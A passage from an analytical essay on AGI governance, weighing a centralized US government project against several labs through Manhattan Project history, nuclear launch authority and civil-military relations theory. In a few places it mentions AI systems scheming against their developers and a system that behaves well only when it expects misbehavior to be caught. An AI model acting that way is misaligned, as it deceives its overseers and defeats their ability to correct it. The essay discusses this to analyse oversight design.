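Scher, who later assessed a US National Project with Barnett, replied that more projects mean more risk. He compared each attempt to build AGI to a draw from an urn of aligned AIs, which do what their developers intend, and misaligned ones. He thinks attack is easier than defense, so one misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe that the aligned ones could not prevent. He therefore argues that the world should draw as rarely as possible. If each draw carried a 5 percent risk, his illustrative figure, five independent draws would carry a risk of about 23 percent.

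One author answered that a single responsible lab might also save the rest. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. Scher gave a shared solution a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets. The author conceded that Scher's argument could be the stronger one once AI became superhuman.

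Scher gives a good reason to keep the number of projects small, but in his urn analogy, an AI counts as a good draw if it obeys its developers, even if a would-be dictator is in charge of them. Hadshar and Davidson are mainly worried about AI that obeys the wrong person.

Scher also argued that any regulation strict enough to limit the draws would amount to centralization, because a central body would decide who may train which models. The author preferred to use the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the large first stage of building a model. The distinction matters because a regulator that can refuse a training run can prevent a system from existing, but has no superintelligence of its own to command.

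Scher illustrated the risk of theft with invented numbers. Suppose spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they attack three labs, and spreading their effort cuts the chance to 33 percent for each, they still succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time. Another reader argued that several labs are only as secure as the weakest. A co-author replied that several labs do not have to match the security of a single project as long as each is secure enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five of them very well. If that is right, the country could get most of the security of a single project without merging the labs.

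Two more readers thought that a single project would be easier to halt, because fewer people would need convincing and researchers who saw an early sign of an AI scheming against them could stop to investigate. The authors agreed, but stopping the project is mainly easier for the people who command it. If the president wants to press on, a merger gives outsiders few new ways to intervene. Congress might benefit, since it would have one public budget to cut instead of several profitable companies to regulate.

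A merger might also slow progress by accident. One reader expected centralization to slow AI massively, and argued that fusion research had nearly stalled after most of its funding went to one reactor design. Another reader attributed fusion's slowdown to immature materials and electronics instead. One author called the case for delaying AI this way reasonable, but did not want a delay that also made the project less competent.

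Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) accepts much of the case for a monopoly, on the grounds that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable, but tentatively favors a coalition of democracies over the United States alone. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These checks would not depend on the president's goodwill the way an internal rule does, though the president would still have to agree to them at the start, and half of the data centers would be in the United States.

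### Whether several labs are already one center of power

Rival labs restrain a president only if the president does not already control them all. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that existing laws seem adequate for the government to take control of AGI as a military technology, and that informal monitoring could grow as AGI approached. A reader on LessWrong imagined a federal agent who asks a lab only to be kept informed, but adds that the government would hate to have to take over. On this view, five outwardly separate labs could all end up following the same instructions.

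The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives this view some support. According to Platformer, the Trump administration threatened to use a wartime production law to make Anthropic allow the use of its software for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* objected to another threat, to label the company a "supply chain risk". It argued that officials were turning a defense against foreign spies into a way to destroy any domestic company without legal review.

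A president can evidently put great pressure on a formally independent lab. But Anthropic could refuse in public, and outsiders could read about the dispute and take sides. If its researchers had worked inside a classified project, the same refusal might have been a personnel matter that nobody else heard about.

Competition does much less to help a refusal succeed. If one lab turns down an order, the president can offer the contract to a competitor, and the prospect of losing business may persuade other labs to comply. Having several labs therefore makes it more likely that outsiders will learn of a bad order, but one of the labs may still carry it out.

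### What other critics find missing

Some critics object more directly to trusting the people who would run the project. Patel asked Aschenbrenner what the point of beating an authoritarian China would be if it meant putting the most important technology under top-down government control. Patel wanted companies from McDonald's to JP Morgan to employ AGI workers, so that the benefits would spread as they did in the Industrial Revolution. By the time of the Anthropic dispute, he had come to reject purely private control too. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, argues for political norms like the post-1945 taboo on nuclear weapons, backed by competition between several powers.

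One LessWrong reader gave up on a draft about a government AGI project after concluding that Trump would appoint someone who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. The reader thought that working with allies might put the project in more responsible hands, but that Trump was unlikely to share that much influence. This is a strong reason to oppose a project under Trump, while Hadshar and Davidson's objection would apply under any president.

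A commenter on *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. The commenter argued that a nuclear arsenal is of limited use to a leader who wants to remake society, because no one can bomb a country into a personal utopia, while an obedient superintelligence would have no such limit. The commenter added that "the government" is a collection of individuals with their own incentives, some of them monstrous, so its checks and balances are no reason to trust it with AGI. Checks exist to set people with different incentives against one another, so this second argument goes too far. But checks work only while those people need each other's cooperation, and superintelligence could end that need.

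Supporters of a national project also acknowledge this problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for such a project, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks.

*The AI guys meet national security*, a newsletter essay from June 2024, criticizes Aschenbrenner for dismissing environmental approval, antitrust concerns and the rest of ordinary politics in the name of beating China. It describes the people building AI as having little knowledge of political limits or interest in them. Those limits include some of the outside checks that a government project would need.

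*Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an essay on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, warns of extreme concentrations of power "if no counter-acting power is in place". *Liberty by Design* suggests one form that power could take. It argues that an executive branch with superintelligence would be too strong for new laws alone to control, so Congress and the courts would need their own AI to oversee it, with humans still in charge. But if a single government project made all the most advanced systems, Congress would have to rely on tools from the organization it was investigating.

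## Command of nuclear weapons from the Manhattan Project to today

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that a democracy can safely command a decisive weapon is that the United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945. But the country built the bomb under different arrangements from those that have controlled it since. Truman began to set today's launch rules only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he meant them to restrain generals rather than presidents. The government AI project Aschenbrenner predicts would look more like the Manhattan Project, whose leaders told almost nobody in Congress what the money was for.

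### Who ran the Manhattan Project

In late 1941 President Roosevelt reserved the main decisions about uranium for a small circle that became known as the Top Policy Group. OSTI, the Energy Department's office for technical information, lists its members as Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office; science administrator James Conant; Vice President Henry Wallace; Secretary of War Henry Stimson; and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. All of them worked for the president. Wallace helped set the policy, so Aschenbrenner's footnote about a vice president who did not know about the project applies only to his successor, Harry Truman, who took office in January 1945.

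The Army took over the program in 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. A new Military Policy Committee had one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush hoped this structure would give scientists better access to decisions.

Groves chose J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, shows how much depended on Groves. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered that he be cleared anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". When Oppenheimer later declined to name a friend whom security officers linked to Soviet espionage, Groves ordered him to answer,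 and he did.

Groves also controlled the counterintelligence group that monitored the project. Its head, John Lansdale, worked in the Pentagon's intelligence branch but reported to Groves. When the War Department reorganized domestic counterintelligence at the end of 1943, Groves moved the group into the project.

His main security rule was compartmentalization, under which people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Scientists complained that it wasted time, and the physicist Leo Szilard later told Congress that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without it. The rule also left most of the workforce unable to object to the bomb, because they did not know what their plant made. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product.

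### What Congress knew

The Manhattan Project's leaders got around Congress's control of money. At first the War Department paid for the project with funds Congress had already given the Army Corps of Engineers. By early 1944 project leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to take from existing budgets, so Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

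On 18 February 1944, Stimson, Marshall and Bush met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders. Marshall explained how atomic bombs might fit into Allied strategy, and the legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June, Stimson and Bush gave a similar briefing to the two Senate party leaders and two senior members of the military spending subcommittee. By then, seven of the 531 members of Congress had been informed.

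Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter, described in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* how the project's money was hidden in a budget line called "expediting production". She read the floor debates on the bill and found no real discussion of what it contained. One senator was invited to the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff. Her work has drawn heavy criticism. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who objected that most of what she presented as new had long been known and that she had made a number of errors. According to Statecraft, eight legislators were informed, but the official history names seven.

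By the following year the project was becoming harder to keep secret. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) reported that 120,000 people worked at the project's sites and that members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from constituents. He had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that the government had spent $1.2 billion on the project. He had declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee had not objected.

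Two legislators pushed harder. Truman, then a senator, led a committee that looked for waste in war spending. The committee decided to visit the project's site in Washington State, but the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, had also given up a planned visit, but in February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him that the project was the War Department's most secret and that he did not know its nature himself. Patterson then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being".

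Stimson had to promise Engel a visit before Engel would agree not to object on the House floor. In May 1945 Engel and four colleagues spent two days at the project's plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Groves guided them, and they came back ready to support the budget. Senators did not visit a site until after Japan surrendered.

One stubborn member of Congress with a vote on the budget could win a small concession because the War Department feared a public argument. But the government had already built the plants by the time he saw them, and the administration had asked Congress for money and silence rather than advice about using the bomb.

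Security officers were less successful against Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, both passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and project agents learned of the spying at the laboratory only in the late summer of 1945. Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, notes that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. He regards it as the template for later secret programs, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress. A future AGI project could easily repeat this pattern, since officials could use the need to keep secrets from a foreign rival as an excuse to withhold information from legislators.

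### The petition and the bombing order

Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. He did not get a full briefing on the bomb until 25 April, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a history of Truman and control of the bomb. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), which Truman received that day, estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. For almost two weeks, the new commander in chief had known very little about the bomb, and work on it had continued without him.

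The people building the bomb found it difficult to reach President Truman. On 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he first made the surrender terms public and Japan rejected them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. They addressed him as commander in chief because, as Szilard wrote in an earlier draft, the "fateful decision" was his.

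According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard sent the petition up the chain of command through the physicist Arthur Compton, then Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and finally Groves. Groves disliked Szilard and thought the petition endangered the project's secrecy. He held it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant marked it "Secret" and filed it. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

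The petition might not have changed Truman's mind. Still, the scientists were among the few people who both understood the weapon and doubted the plan, and their only authorized route to the president was through the general whose plan it was. They had also lost most of their leverage, because they were making a request rather than refusing to work, and their part of the work was largely done by mid-July.

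Groves wrote the bombing order, Marshall and Stimson approved it, and Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff, signed it. *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* directed the Army's strategic air commander to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. It also ordered further attacks "as soon as made ready", so the crews could drop the second bomb without a new decision.

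Truman never approved the atomic bombing of Japan in writing. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, a website on the history of launch authority, describes his role as peripheral. He agreed verbally to plans already under way, and he may not have understood that two bombs would fall so soon after each other. Groves later called the president's decision "one of noninterference". On 30 July 1945, Stimson sent Truman an urgent cable, now at the Truman Library, asking him to approve a press statement about the bomb.

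On 10 August 1945, the day after the second atomic bomb was dropped on Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back on the memo the same day that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President" (Wellerstein 2018, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*). Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

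The chain of command obeyed Truman's instruction at once. He could have given it in July, but nobody beneath him had needed a further decision from him or pressed him to make one. A president with legal command of an operation may have little influence on it until he asks what will happen next.

Under the Quebec Agreement, Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance, the United States needed British consent to use the atomic bomb on Japan, and Britain gave it in July 1945. But Britain had no way to enforce this veto once the Americans no longer wanted to grant it. By early 1946 the two countries had reduced consent to "prior consultation", and in 1948 they voided the agreement. By 1950 Truman would say only that he wished to keep the British prime minister informed.

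### What Congress added in 1946

After the war Congress had to decide who would run the program. Truman first backed the May-Johnson bill. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it in October 1945, arguing that only a commission with sweeping powers could prevent misuse of atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive, many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against the bill. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

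The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a standing committee with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Three years earlier, the seven congressional leaders who knew of the program had been sworn to silence.

Some of the Chicago scientists whose petition was filed away in the summer of 1945 won much of what they wanted a year later, once they could speak to legislators and reporters. Congress could not write rules for the bomb until the public knew it existed. That was too late for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the United States was then the only country with the bomb and had time to debate. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence follows AGI within a year or two and settles the military balance, Congress might not have as much time to correct a badly designed AI project.

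The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not specify who could order a nuclear attack. It put the weapons in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces could get them only if the president ordered a transfer. This physically prevented the generals from using the bomb on their own. They asked for custody many times, but Truman thought they would treat the bomb as an ordinary military weapon. He let them hold no complete bombs until 1951, and never more than nine.

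Truman's successors gave up civilian custody of nuclear weapons. New designs came with the nuclear material sealed inside, so nobody could store it separately, and planners wanted forces that could respond quickly to a Soviet attack. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons. A change in technology and a demand for speed were enough to shift custody to the military, without any president having to renounce civilian control. AI developers also face changing technology and a demand for speed.

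The institutions created in 1946 did not last either. President Ford signed the law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and Congress dissolved the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026), John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman, writes that four House committees now share jurisdiction over nuclear weapons, while two appropriations subcommittees divide the money. He thinks Congress has become too deferential to the military and focuses on the details of programs instead of asking what the weapons are for.

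Garamendi's main example is Sentinel, a new land-based missile. The Pentagon estimated its cost at $77.7 billion in 2020 and about $141 billion in 2024, and Garamendi complains that Congress failed to hold hearings on the delays and overruns. He is not a neutral source, having opposed the missile for years, but the cost increase is on record. He also gives examples of Congress using its power to keep weapons. It has required the president to maintain at least 400 intercontinental missiles, and it funded a nuclear weapon that the Biden administration wanted to cancel.

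### Who can order a launch today

For three years after Hiroshima, the government had no formal policy on who could order a nuclear attack. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff might use the bomb on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. That September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, reserved the decision for the president.

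*The President and the Bomb* stresses that the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons came from directives rather than from any statute. In 1950 the White House wrongly said that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb's use. Later defenders of the arrangement have mostly cited the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Truman himself wanted control because he feared what the generals would do. The arrangement restrained the military but left open who would check the president.

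Today the president would normally confer with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers before ordering a launch, but does not have to. The president uses a code to prove his or her identity to officers at a military command center, who send an encrypted message to the crews of the missiles, submarines or bombers. The secretary of defense has no veto, although many people believe a launch needs the secretary's agreement.

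The mistaken belief that a second person must agree with the president probably comes from the two-person rule, which applies lower down the chain of command. In a missile launch center, for example, two officers must confirm that the order is genuine and act together to carry it out. This prevents one disturbed or disloyal officer from starting a nuclear war. The officers check whether the order came through the proper channel, but not whether the president had a good reason to give it.

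The design follows from the "always/never dilemma", a term that The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* takes from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, so that enemies believe the threat, and must never go off otherwise. Each extra person with a veto makes a wrongful launch less likely, but makes it easier for an enemy to block a rightful one by killing that person or cutting a telephone line. Cold War presidents worried a great deal about a Soviet strike that would arrive within half an hour. Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

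### Whether officers would refuse

On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing titled *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. It was the first hearing on launch authority by any congressional committee since 1976, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Senators of both parties worried about President Trump's temperament and his threats against North Korea. All three witnesses defended the existing safeguards and advised caution about changing them.

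*Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (PBS, 2017) reports Senate testimony by Robert Kehler, a retired general who had run Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. Kehler said that the military must follow legal orders but not illegal ones, and that the usual legal limits on force also apply to nuclear weapons. When a senator asked what would happen after a commander declined to proceed, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, said a president could replace a commander or defense secretary who resisted.

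Feaver, the third witness, put more weight on the number of people involved. The Washington Times (2017) quoted him as saying that a president who wanted to strike without an imminent threat would need many people to cooperate, and that "they would be asking the questions that would slow down that process". This is plausible if a president suddenly demands a war, but much less reassuring if radar appears to show incoming missiles and the president has only minutes to decide. Nobody would have time for questions, and a counterattack would look lawful to most officers.

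A refusal also depends on someone recognizing that the order is illegal. Military lawyers review the standing nuclear war plans in advance, so an order to carry out one of them would seem lawful. A senior commander who knew why the president had given the order would have the best chance to object, since a missile crew would see only a valid code.

The testimony therefore suggests that officers can refuse, and that some probably would, but that the law gives a refusing officer no power to stop the president from asking someone else. A refusal might still give the cabinet or Congress a few hours to act, if someone told them about it.

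### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Officials reportedly tried twice to add a check of their own. In the summer of 1974, during the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger worried about the president's state of mind. He is said to have told senior officers to check any unusual White House order, including a nuclear launch order, with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on it. Nobody has produced a written instruction, and accounts differ about exactly what he said.

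The second episode came on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called together officers from the Pentagon's command center to go over the launch procedure. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in their 2021 book *Peril* that Milley told them he had to be involved. Milley told the Senate that September that he had only reminded them of the existing process, in which he advises the president and helps pass on orders, and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command.

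If Milley accurately described what he told the officers, he did nothing irregular. But if he meant that they should ignore an authenticated order until he agreed, he was claiming a veto that no law gives the chairman. Schlesinger had a stronger claim to authority because he was a Senate-confirmed civilian in the chain of command, but he could not give himself or Kissinger the right to overrule the president.

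Many people would be glad that both men acted, but their method would work just as well for a general who wanted to stop a sound decision by an elected president. Congress and the voters learned of the interventions only afterward, so they could not judge them in time or hold anyone to limits. Such a check also depends on who holds the office. A president who hears that the last chairman interfered can choose a more obedient one, and the next crisis may then have no safeguard.

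In both cases the formal process of removing the president had begun but was slow. The House Judiciary Committee had approved articles of impeachment against Nixon by the end of July 1974, and the House impeached Trump a week after the riot. Either president could still have ordered a nuclear strike while the process was under way. Insiders improvised because the external checks take days or months and a launch takes minutes. If Congress wants somebody to be able to delay a launch order, it would be safer to give a named person that power by law, though presidents would probably call this an intrusion on their command.

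### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Reserving the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, as Truman did on 10 August 1945, is practical because the weapons do one thing, they can stay in storage until needed, and no president has ordered their use in war since. An AGI project would need frequent decisions about which model to train next, who may use the best one, which foreign networks it should enter and how to interpret its output. No president could approve each of these personally. Most of the authority would pass to the head of the project or to the AI systems themselves under general instructions, as it passed to the bomber crews in July 1945 under an order to keep attacking as new bombs arrived.

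Custody of an AGI system would also be harder to separate from the ability to use it. In 1947 a civilian commission could keep the bombs while the Air Force kept the planes, but the developers of an AGI system would have a working one as soon as they finished training it. A separate agency could control access to certain uses, but the system it supervised would already be running.

Nuclear weapons are also safer because hardly anyone wants to use them. Garamendi cites Colin Powell's view that they are militarily useless, and political scientist Nina Tannenwald's research on a "taboo" that has made their use illegitimate. A president who ordered an unprovoked nuclear strike would shock nearly everyone who had to carry it out. Superintelligence, by contrast, would be useful for medicine, intelligence work, budgeting, political strategy and much else. Officials would see it used every day, so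 few would be alarmed if the president asked to use it a little more.

Finally, a nuclear attack is impossible to hide, so people can ask afterward who ordered it. But if a president or project chief told an AI system to monitor political opponents or slant its advice to Congress, people outside the project might be unable to detect it.

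## Theories of civil-military relations applied to an AGI project

A military strong enough to defeat a country's enemies is also strong enough to seize power at home. Peter Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong*, treats this as the central concern of civil-military relations, the field that studies how governments and societies control their armed forces. A military AGI project would pose the same problem, and its commander might be able to use the AI both to seize a country and to run it.

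Laws alone cannot solve the problem because, as ACOUP's *Collections* (2025) observes, they bind armed people only "to the degree that they collectively agree to be restrained". The field's best-known theories try to explain why soldiers agree. Samuel Huntington credited professional pride, Morris Janowitz credited close ties to civilian society, and Feaver emphasizes the expectation of punishment.

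### Professional pride or ties to society

Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) distinguishes two kinds of civilian control. Under subjective control, one group of civilians increases its power over the military, for instance by promoting officers who share its politics. Huntington distrusted this method because civilians are rarely united, so control by one party or branch comes at the expense of the others. He preferred objective control, in which civilians decide when and why to use force, officers decide how, and neither group interferes in the other's decisions. He expected officers who focused on their profession to stay "politically sterile and neutral" and obey any legitimate government.

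Janowitz's *The Professional Soldier* (1960) treats military decisions as inherently political. Because any clash might escalate to nuclear war, Janowitz wanted officers to become a constabulary force "committed to the minimum use of force" (quoted in The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks*). Soldiers and civilians would make decisions together, and officers' education and sense of honor would keep them loyal. He warned that an isolated military might come to serve its own needs instead of society's.

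Huntington's division of labor between civilian leaders and military officers would be hard to maintain in an AGI project. Aschenbrenner's example of a crisis decision, whether to delay the next training run, is technical, military and political at once, so neither the president nor the officers could claim sole authority over it. Janowitz's model of shared decisions fits better, although it is harder to tell afterward who was responsible when a committee decides.

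Cold War history also counts against Huntington. He predicted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, that the United States could never build the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless its society's outlook changed, but the country built them anyway. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that Feaver thinks civilians controlled those forces by the subjective method, which Huntington distrusted.

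American officers still learn Huntington's ideas. Risa Brooks, a political scientist, argues in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that these ideas teach deference to civilians but weaken civilian control in practice. Officers who regard operations as their own territory resent questions from civilians, and civilians who accept this division stop asking them. Huntington even thought that a "militarily absurd" order on a purely military matter could justify disobedience. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 63 percent of veterans who had served at high levels thought an officer could properly resign over an unwise order, up from 28 percent in the late 1990s. In the 2013 survey, 23 percent thought an officer should resist such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. An unwise order can be lawful, so these views go well beyond a duty to refuse criminal orders.

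She also describes the opposite failure, in which some officers may believe that staying out of politics requires them to defer to civilians "whatever the request", even when a president uses the military for partisan advantage. In an AGI project, a president might ask for an analysis of which voters to target before an election, and an officer who had learned to see politics as outside their job might pass the request along.

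### When an agent complies

*Armed Servants* (Feaver 2003) applies economists' model of employers and employees to civil-military relations. Civilian leaders are the principals, who assign work, and officers are the agents, who often know more about the job and may want different things. An officer "works" by doing what the civilians want and "shirks" by pursuing other aims. Shirking includes open disobedience, foot-dragging and leaks to the press.

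In simplified form, an agent complies when:

gain from shirking < chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × penalty

Suppose an official in an AGI project could meet a deadline by hiding a failed safety test. With invented numbers for illustration, say that meeting the deadline is worth 10 points to the official and losing their career would subtract 100.

| Situation | Detection | Punishment if detected | Expected cost | Result |
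|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspectors visit regularly | 40% | 50% | 20 | Reports the failed test |
| Only a few colleagues have access | 10% | 50% | 5 | Hides it |
| Inspectors visit, but the president protects the official | 40% | 5% | 2 | Hides it |

Harsher treatment of people who get caught does little to make up for secrecy. With a 10 percent chance of detection, even punishing everyone who is caught would raise the expected penalty to only 10 points, the same as the gain.

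Few people calculate like this, and the inequality leaves out conscience. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the military services to agency theory. Feaver's model still explains some history that Huntington's does not. Civilians and officers wanted very different things during the Cold War, and officers mostly complied because civilians could monitor them easily and officers expected to be punished for disobeying. Truman had fired General Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero, for insubordination during the Korean War.

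Presidents do not always punish officers who shirk. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military but still served out his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Presidents lose support when they fire a popular officer, and some would rather tolerate the shirking.

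### Leaders, officers, scientists and AI systems

The theories best fit the relationship between elected leaders and military officers. Officers swear an oath, spend decades in one institution, and answer to superiors who can end their careers. Rosa Brooks's *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) recounts that in the first two months of his second term, President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, several other senior officers, and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Brooks concludes that displeasing him ends even an illustrious career. Fear of dismissal deters officers from sabotaging sound policies, but also from objecting to improper orders. Agency theory counts both as shirking if the president is the principal.

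Lab scientists are harder to control than military officers. Most have not spent their careers in the military, and they can often find well-paid work elsewhere. The officers above them may not understand the research well enough to notice shirking, and may hesitate to punish someone they cannot replace, much as Groves cleared Oppenheimer despite warnings about his politics. A professional code might help, but AI research has no equivalent of the officer's oath or the court-martial.

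Scientists could, however, give the president a second source of expertise. *How do We Watch the Watchers* (Pimenta 2023) adds a second agent to Feaver's model, the civilian staff of defense ministries. In Brazil the military dominated the ministry, which could bias policy. A president with both officers and scientists in an AGI project could compare their accounts, but only if both groups could reach the president. In 1945 Szilard's petition had to pass through Groves, so Truman never got to compare the two groups' accounts.

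The theories fit AI systems worst. Officers take pride in professional standards partly because they care what their colleagues think, and they fear punishment because they have careers and freedom to lose. Developers can train an AI system to follow rules that resemble a professional code, but whoever controls the training can change the rules. Developers can also retrain or shut down a system that misbehaves, which may fix the fault but deters misbehavior only if the system wants to avoid retraining. A system with that motive might behave well only when it expected misbehavior to be caught.

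Rulers may welcome a system that lacks personal motives. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) observed that a leader with autonomous weapons need not worry about whether the weapons will keep supporting a policy or ask for a raise. The inequality predicts that a system with nothing to gain from shirking will obey even without a penalty, which is reassuring only to people who trust the person giving the orders.

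Misconduct might become easier to detect. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they think out loud and create records that other AI systems can check. It recommends that the government log its use of AI comprehensively and flag suspicious behavior to outside bodies such as congressional committees. Outside reporting matters because auditors who report only to the president could catch systems that disobey the president, but Congress would not learn about improper orders that the systems carried out.

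### Who controls the civilian at the top

Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver mainly ask how civilians control soldiers and say much less about who controls the president. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes two steps of delegation, in which the public gives authority to the government and the government gives the military the job of using force. Theories of civilian control mostly concern the second step, but a president who misused an AGI project would be abusing the authority the public gave the government in the first.

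Common tests of civilian control have the same limit. One speaker on a Lawfare podcast asked whether the military will carry out policies it advises against, and thought American forces had shown that they will. An AI system that carried out every order would pass this test, however bad the orders were. Rosa Brooks illustrates the problem in an essay about threats to democracy, where she writes of 2025 that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military". Carrie Lee, another speaker on the podcast, treats the field of civil-military relations as broader than civilian control.

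She argues that the field grew out of a belief that the military was the main institution able to overthrow democracy by force. Her counterexample is the Department of Government Efficiency, a small team under Elon Musk that took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems in early 2025. With help from AI tools, it and other agencies put thousands of employees on leave within weeks. Because the team needed no soldiers and had the president's authority, a scholar who looked only for disobedience by generals would have found nothing wrong.

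The agency inequality can apply to presidents too, with Congress and the voters as principals. A president's improper order inside a classified AI project is unlikely to be detected or to lead to removal from office. The expected penalty would then be small even if the punishment itself were severe, so under this model there is little reason to expect restraint from a president who stood to gain a lot.

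Huntington considered the division of authority over the military between the president and Congress a defect. In his 1956 article *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, he argued that the Constitution now "obstructs the achievement of civilian control" because this division can draw officers into quarrels between the two branches. For an AGI project, the division is valuable because it gives an insider who distrusts the president a second lawful authority to turn to.

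During the constitutional crisis of 1867–68, General Ulysses Grant had to choose between obeying the president and the law, and he chose the law. Reader Supported News' *The Lecture I Couldn't Give* recounts that President Andrew Johnson fired his secretary of war and tried to give the job to Grant, who already commanded the Army. Congress warned Grant that he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for five years if he took it. Johnson offered to pay the fine and serve the sentence himself, which in terms of agency theory was an attempt to cut Grant's penalty to zero.

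Fear of prison may explain part of Grant's choice, since Johnson could hardly have served the sentence for him. But Congress could threaten Grant only because it knew about the appointment. Otherwise, Grant would have had to rely on his own judgment of the law.

A foreign threat may strengthen civilian control of soldiers while weakening Congress's control of the president. *Agency Theory*, an essay on Feaver's work, summarizes Michael Desch's argument that civilian control is weakest when the outside threat is lowest. If Desch is right, a race with China would make officers more obedient. It would probably also make Congress more reluctant to question the president, as in 1944, when the few legislators who knew about the atomic bomb helped hide its cost.

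### Why a coup needs many people

Research on coups shows what kind of help a leader would need to escape every check. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson distinguishes two types of coup. In a military coup, officers seize power from the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office gradually removes the checks, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state.

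In *Seizing Power*, Singh views a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to join the side that the others will join. Orbach (2017), in a review of the book titled *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, contrasts this view with the ideas that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or the more popular side, as in an election. Singh examined 471 attempted coups from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and interviewed participants for 300 hours. Officers told Singh that they had backed the likely winner.

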